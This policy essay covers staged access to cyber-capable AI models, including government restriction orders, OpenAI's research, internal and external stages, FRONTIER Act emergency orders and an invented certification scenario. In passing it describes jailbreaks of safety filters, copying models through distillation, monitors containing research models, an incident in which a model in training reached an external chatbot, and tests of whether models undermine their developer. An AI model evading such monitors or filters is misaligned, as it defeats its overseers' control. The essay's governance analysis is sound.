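The security case for restricting access is that if a model can find thousands of flaws in common software, the software's makers should have time to repair them before criminals can use the same model. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure.

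This can protect organisations that never get access. If Microsoft uses the model to repair a flaw in Windows, a village clinic benefits as soon as it installs the update. But a regional water company that runs its own 20-year-old control software gains very little, since none of the partners is likely to examine that code. It has to wait for access, and may then have to find and repair the flaws just as attackers start looking for them.

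The June order directs the Department of Homeland Security to make cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. It is not clear that any of them has received a covered model this way.

Foreign users have the least protection. The order of 12 June targeted them, and a hospital in Toronto or a bank in Frankfurt had no way to comply with it. It was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner under the August framework. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) treats restrictions on organisations outside the United States as an open question for the firm's clients. Companies abroad that build products on American models now have to plan for the possibility that they will suddenly lose access to one.

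Only a handful of companies attended the August briefing, and Semafor noted that those left out might have to decide whether to join a process they could not read about. Nolan reports that small and open-source developers fear customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. The framework excludes open models, which spares their developers a delay and could help some of them. But the exclusion leaves a large security gap, because officials cannot recall an open model after its release, and some of the most capable ones come from Chinese companies that worry U.S. officials.

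### The cases compared

In the table, "not established" means that public accounts do not settle the matter. The last column covers any formal role in deciding who got access, not in testing the model.

| Case | Published criteria | Time limit | Who decided | Reasons given | Appeal | Outside certifier's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Priority groups for entry; none for widening | None announced | Anthropic | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Not established | None known |
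| Trusted Access for Cyber, from February | Identity and account-security checks; differences between tiers not established | None known | OpenAI | Help defenders while limiting misuse | Not established | None known |
| Voluntary review under the June order | Classified test; unpublished framework | 30 days for the government; none for the partner phase | NSA director designates models; developer and government select partners | General security aims; reasons for individual decisions not established | None in the order | None in the order |
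| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | None | None known; controls lasted 18 days | Commerce Department | No details in the letter; an official later cited a jailbreak | Not established; Anthropic negotiated | None known; a government centre tested the safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | None | "Coming weeks"; the preview lasted 13 days | Government approved customers, by Altman's account | General cyber risk; reason for ending the preview not established | Not established | None known, though METR tested the model |
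| GPT-6 Astra, September | Not established | Not established | OpenAI; any government role not established | "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's own framework | Not established | None known, though SecureBio tested the model |

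## What a defined route to wider availability contains

A defined route to wider availability sets out, before the first user gets access, how others can join, what will end the restricted stage, and who will decide. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group in June 2026, a hospital outside the group could not find out any of this.

### The elements of a route

A route begins with named stages, and each needs a description of who may use the model and what it will do for them. "Trusted partners" is too vague for applicants to tell whether they qualify. They could tell from "any organisation that maintains software installed on at least a million computers", even though that description is narrow.

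The route should then state what evidence is needed to move the model to the next stage, who decides, by what date, and what happens if the date passes without a decision. The decision-maker should give written reasons, and somebody else should hear appeals. The route should also list the events that would move the model back a stage, such as someone discovering a new way around its safeguards.

These elements depend on each other. A deadline has little effect if officials can ignore it, and a developer can hardly appeal against a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. Officials can accept some doubt before each step towards wider access if they can restore the old limits within a day, but they would have to be almost certain if they could never reverse a release. They can restore the limits only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Nobody can recall a model after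 its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so publishing them needs the strongest evidence.

### More users or fewer safeguards

A developer can widen access by admitting more people or by letting the same people do more. A rough formula separates the two:

expected harm = number of users × chance that each misuses the model × harm from each misuse

Evidence that supports admitting more users is of little use for deciding whether to let existing users do more. Suppose the security teams of 50 hospitals have a model that refuses to write attack code. To admit another 5,000 hospitals, the developer needs evidence that its identity checks and monitoring still work at that size. Letting the original 50 teams use the model to write attack code increases the harm from each misuse, so the developer needs to know what the model can do without the filter.

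A period without incidents in a small group is also weak evidence that a large group will be safe. If each organisation has a 1% chance per month of letting a criminal into its account, 40 organisations will get through a month without an incident about two-thirds of the time (0.99⁴⁰). With 4,000 organisations, the developer should expect about 40 incidents a month.

A single release can reach more users while tightening the filters. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the public models with tighter filters than vetted users had. If either company later relaxes the public filters, that should count as a new step with its own evidence, even if the number of users stays the same. A concept that could help is "substantial modification," which the FRONTIER Act as introduced defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.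 The bill's examples include publishing the model's weights and letting customers fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes).

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. It divides the handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The fullest account is a 2026 article in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*.

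In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. The model has no live internet connection, and monitors follow everything it does. Before the internal stage, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors could detect it if it didn't. Employees then use the model for real work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before external release, the company runs more safety tests and looks again at the alerts from internal use. Outsiders also test its most capable models.

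One clear condition for moving back is a monitor detecting that a research model has reached the internet. The system then alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. OpenAI wrote this rule because of an incident on 20 September, when a configuration error let a model in training send a question to an external chatbot. Monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work did not stop for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

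OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company also paused limited employee access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. The company used those failures to write new tests. The missed failures are a good argument for having an internal stage.

Much else depends on the company's judgement. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But neither news account specifies a pass mark for any of the reviews, a deadline for OpenAI's decision, or a duty to publish reasons for holding a model back.

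It is also not entirely clear who decides. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). 日本時事新聞 describes the November account as one in which the advisory group "may" check decisions at each stage and the board committee still has oversight.

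A bigger limitation for customers is that the external stage covers everyone outside the company. OpenAI counts its vetted programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, among that stage's safeguards. The three stages therefore help explain how a model becomes available outside the company, but a water company that wants to move from ordinary access to Daybreak would learn very little from them.

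### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without government approval and let the Secretary of Commerce restrict them afterward. The bill is about to lapse, but its section on emergency orders is the most detailed official attempt so far to state how a restriction begins and ends.

The Secretary could restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text, the order could apply to everyone or only to particular people, uses or channels of access, and could depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. The Secretary could therefore stop the public from using a model for hacking while software companies continued to use it for repairs.

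In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that point.

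Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it. If the developer could remove the danger with a particular fix, the order would have to describe the fix. A developer that thought it had met the criteria could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer within 14 days.

The developer could also ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days. The Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. The weakness is that the Secretary would both issue the order and decide the hearing. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, so a restriction that the Secretary dropped after 45 days might never come before a judge.

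The Commerce Department's export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so an identical restriction under this bill could easily have ended before a hearing was finished. But Anthropic would have received written reasons for the order and written conditions for lifting it. It seems to have had neither in June. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still avoid this limit by citing another ground, such as trade policy.

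A certifier would have a formal role in starting this process. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. It would also have to report within seven days of learning that one of its earlier favourable findings no longer held. The bill gives IVOs no matching role in ending a restriction. However, an order could make a favourable IVO report one of its criteria for lifting the restriction, and the Under Secretary could require a new assessment to check whether a fix had worked.

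The table compares the two examples.

| Element | OpenAI's November account | Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Research, internal, external | Provisional order, final order, renewals |
| Evidence for wider access | Kinds of test; no pass mark given | Criteria that each order must state |
| Who decides | The company, with oversight by a board committee | The Secretary of Commerce |
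| Deadline | None given | 45 days, then 90 days at a time; 14 days for an application to lift |
| If nobody decides | Not stated; the model presumably stays where it is | The restriction ends |
| Written reasons | Test results at release; nothing on individual refusals | Required; the public sees final orders, renewals and decisions to lift |
| Appeal | None mentioned | Hearing before the Secretary, then a federal court |
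| Moving back | Automatic for a research model that reaches the internet; otherwise by judgement | A new order |

The bill's main gap is models that are dangerous but don't pose an imminent catastrophe. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have ways to make companies fix weaknesses in their safeguards earlier. A staged route could provide one, because officials could keep a model at its current stage without declaring an emergency.

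### How a restriction loses value

Restricting a model that can hack is useful mainly because it gives defenders time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells tools to those defenders, but the basic point is sound.

Restricting access brings the most benefit at the start. If a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in common software and defenders repair 30% of the remaining flaws each month, they will repair 300 in the first month but only about 50 in the sixth. The disadvantage to people without access does not shrink in the same way. A company with its own unusual software, for example, needs the model as much in the sixth month as in the first.

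Attackers may also get a similar model elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best openly available models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Once an open model catches up, restricting the closed model no longer keeps its abilities from criminals but still keeps them from some defenders.

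These estimates don't justify a fixed expiry date. Epoch's estimate is for general ability, and the lag for any one dangerous skill may be quite different. The institute's estimate is more relevant, but a model that completes practice tasks may still fail against a network with people defending it. Both estimates describe the recent past, and the gap could widen if open developers run short of computing power or stop publishing their best models.

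Wider access can also shorten the lag. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that someone can train a second model on a frontier model's answers, copying some of its abilities without its safeguards. Every new group of users makes a copier harder to detect. This is a reason to check for copying at each stage, but probably a poor reason to keep honest users out indefinitely.

After about four months, anyone who wants to keep a cyber restriction should have to show that it still has an effect. They could test the best open model on the same tasks and count how many important software flaws are still unrepaired. Time alone does much less to make models restricted over biological weapons safer to release, because nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen.

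### A cyber-capable model in three stages

In this invented example, a developer has a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. A public safety authority decides when the model may move from one stage of access to the next.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 software makers and operators of critical services | Any organisation that passes checks on its identity and account security | The public |
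| What the model will do | Find flaws, repair them and write working attack code | Find and repair flaws; write attack code only for systems the user owns | Find and repair flaws; write no attack code |
| Start | 1 March | 31 May at the latest, if approved | 30 August at the latest, if approved |

To pass the first gate, the developer must show that software owners have repaired every critical flaw found in stage 1, or have had at least 45 days to do so. Its monitors must also catch at least 95 of 100 misuse attempts staged by a certifier. The second gate requires that experts spend 200 hours attacking the filters for the public without finding a jailbreak that unlocks more than one kind of cyberattack.

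Each review takes 60 days. The authority has five days to say whether anything is missing from the application. The certifier reports by day 35, the developer replies by day 45, and the authority decides by day 60. The authority can pause the review only once, for no more than 30 days, so that it can't keep postponing the decision by asking more questions.

In its report, the certifier marks each criterion as "met", "not met" or "could not assess", and gives the evidence, the assurance level and any dissent. Apollo Research uses a similar method in its work at OpenAI. According to the plan as quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo will assess four separate claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine their developer and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Assessing claims separately makes it harder for a good result on one to hide a missing result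 on another. At a gate, "could not assess" should count as "not met", because otherwise the developer would gain from refusing access.

The developer applies on 1 April. The 40 users have reported 41 critical flaws, and by the time of the certifier's report, the owners have repaired 38 and had more than 45 days to deal with the other three. The monitors caught 97 of the 100 staged attempts. The model therefore passes, and stage 2 begins on 31 May. This decision still carries risk, because the true detection rate could be about 92% and some organisation may depend on software with one of the three unrepaired flaws. The authority should make sure that any such organisation gets a warning before stage 2 begins.

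The rules must also specify when the model returns to an earlier stage. If criminals use a stage 2 account in an attack, the developer suspends that account and reports the incident. If someone finds a jailbreak that gives ordinary stage 2 users the stage 1 abilities again, the developer must return to the stage 1 rules within 24 hours. The authority then has 14 days to confirm or reverse that step. Without this distinction, one careless user could cause thousands of others to lose access.

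If everything goes to plan, the public gets the model six months after the first users, which is within the institute's four-to-seven-month range. An open model with similar abilities might therefore arrive before stage 3. A fourth stage with another 60-day review probably wouldn't be worth the delay. The authority could save time by having the certifier start work on the public filters during stage 2, before the formal application.

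### Two certifiers at the second gate

The authority requires two certifiers at the second gate because a public release is much harder to contain. The developer applies on 1 July. Certifier A spends its 200 hours on known kinds of jailbreak and finds nothing serious. Certifier B uses another AI model to write and refine its attacks, and after 150 hours finds a jailbreak that unlocks three kinds of cyberattack.

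The developer objects that B went far beyond 200 hours of expert effort because its AI tried more prompts than a human team could write in a year. The objection is reasonable if the rules do not mention AI assistance. The rules should have set limits in advance on both expert hours and computing costs. The computing limit should be generous, because real attackers can use AI too.

The rules also need to specify whether both certifiers must approve. If one approval were enough, B's finding would have no effect. If both must approve but nobody can challenge a failing result, one careless certifier could block a safe model. The authority therefore sends B's jailbreak to a third team, which tries it on the same version of the model, and pauses the review period during the test. This moves the latest date for a decision from 30 August to 29 September.

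If the third team gets the same result, access does not widen. The authority tells the developer in writing that B's jailbreak unlocked three kinds of attack, that the other criteria are met in full, and that the next review will cover only the new filter and take 20 days. The developer then knows what to fix and does not have to pay for the whole assessment again.

If the third team cannot make the jailbreak work within its own time limit, the authority should find out why before dismissing B's finding. The developer may have changed the filter after B's test. If so, A's clean result is also out of date, and both certifiers should test the new version. If the version is the same and B cannot demonstrate the jailbreak either, the finding should not block the release.

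Organisations in stage 2 keep their access during the dispute unless the jailbreak also works on their version. The authority could also approve part of the release. For example, if the jailbreak works only in sessions that last several hours, it could allow public access with a limit on session length, and the developer could apply to remove the limit later. Partial approval is possible only because the rules treat the number of users and the strength of the safeguards as separate decisions.

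### When nobody decides in time

Suppose the authority misses the deadline on 10 of 50 reviews, and two of those 10 models are unsafe. If a missed deadline counts as approval, the two unsafe models are released more widely. If it counts as refusal, eight safe models stay restricted, perhaps permanently. Automatic approval may be worse in practice than in this example, because the authority is more likely to be late on difficult cases, and those are more likely to involve unsafe models.

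The default also changes how people behave. If silence means approval, a developer has a reason to answer questions slowly, and an official running out of time has a reason to refuse without a proper review. If silence means refusal, an official can avoid blame by doing nothing, because the public will hear about an attack that used an approved model but probably not about attacks that a restricted model could have prevented.

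A deadline can affect decisions even if nothing happens automatically when it is missed. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return works to deadlines for its reviews. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug is not automatically approved. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that approvals bunched in the two months before the deadline, and that drugs approved in those months had more safety problems later. The odds that a company later withdrew such a drug for safety reasons were about 5.5 times those for other drugs, but this estimate is imprecise because there were few withdrawals (confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

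FDA officials said that the study contained errors and that the agency's own figures did not support its conclusion. The researchers corrected some of the data but stood by their main finding. Even if the pattern is real, deadline pressure may not be the cause, because drugs with worrying evidence could take longer to review and turn out to be more dangerous. The study is still a reason to watch for rushed decisions. An AI authority could publish how many of its approvals came in the last week before a deadline and repeat more of the tests in those cases.

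The European Union handles missing evidence about medicines differently. It can grant a conditional marketing authorisation to a drug for an unmet medical need when the benefit of having it immediately outweighs the risk of incomplete data. The authorisation lasts one year, so the company must apply to renew it annually. The company must also carry out the studies it promised, and it can get an ordinary authorisation once it has supplied the missing evidence.

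This puts the work on the company, which has the evidence and wants the product on the market. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would put it on the Secretary, because a restriction would end after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. That sensibly protects a company from an official who dislikes it, but the restriction could end while the danger remains.

Annual renewal does not guarantee a quick decision. The EU conditionally authorised ataluren, a drug for a severe muscle-wasting disease, in 2014. It refused to renew the authorisation only in 2025, after further studies had failed to confirm that the drug worked. Withdrawing a drug is hard when patients have few alternatives, and withdrawing a model would also be hard if thousands of hospitals had come to rely on it for security.

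If the authority misses its deadline, the best default probably depends on what the certifiers found and whether the change would widen access or loosen safeguards. If every certifier approved, the next group of users should get access with the safeguards that the certifiers tested. Safeguards should never be loosened by default. If a certifier has reported a serious problem, the restriction should continue for 30 days, after which a named senior official must sign and publish the reasons for keeping it. The official would have to do so again every 90 days, with new evidence about unrepaired flaws and comparable open models. An official could still prolong an unjustified restriction, but would have to defend it publicly each time.

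### People who get access later

Early access to a new model is worth money. For example, two security companies might compete for a contract to protect a chain of hospitals. If only one can use the model, it can find flaws that its rival misses, and the hospitals may have signed a five-year contract by the time the rival gets access. If the winner got early access through personal contacts, it may not be the better company.

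Published criteria would help, as would giving every applicant a reasoned answer within perhaps 14 days and a chance to have someone else review the decision. The FRONTIER Act would give hearings to developers but not to customers who lose access. When more organisations qualify than the first stage can take, a lottery would be fairer than choosing the best known. The authority could also reserve 10 of the 40 places for water companies, small hospitals and others that run critical services on little money. These organisations would need help as well as access, because a hospital with one IT technician can do little with a list of 200 flaws.

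In return for early access, users should report any flaw they find to the owner of the affected software within a few days, and should not be allowed to keep it secret to sell protection against it. Their experience is useful evidence at the first gate, but they should have no vote on whether to open it, because some of them profit while it stays closed.

Delay also affects developers unequally. A start-up that spends $5 million a month would spend $10 million during a 60-day review, possibly with nothing else to sell, while a large developer would still have income from its older models. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, compares a badly designed system to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, each appointment takes nine months, and engineers never learn why a design failed. It argues that such a shortage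 of inspectors works like a ban. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FRONTIER Act, which would require only very large developers to hire an IVO, but it is a fair warning about any route that requires a certifier at every stage.

A shorter review for models that add little to what the public already has would reduce the problem. Once one developer's model has reached stage 3, a rival with a similar model should be able to skip the first stage if its safeguards pass the same tests. Otherwise, the first company to reach stage 3 would have the market to itself for months, even though defenders would already have had time to repair their software, which was the main reason for the delay.
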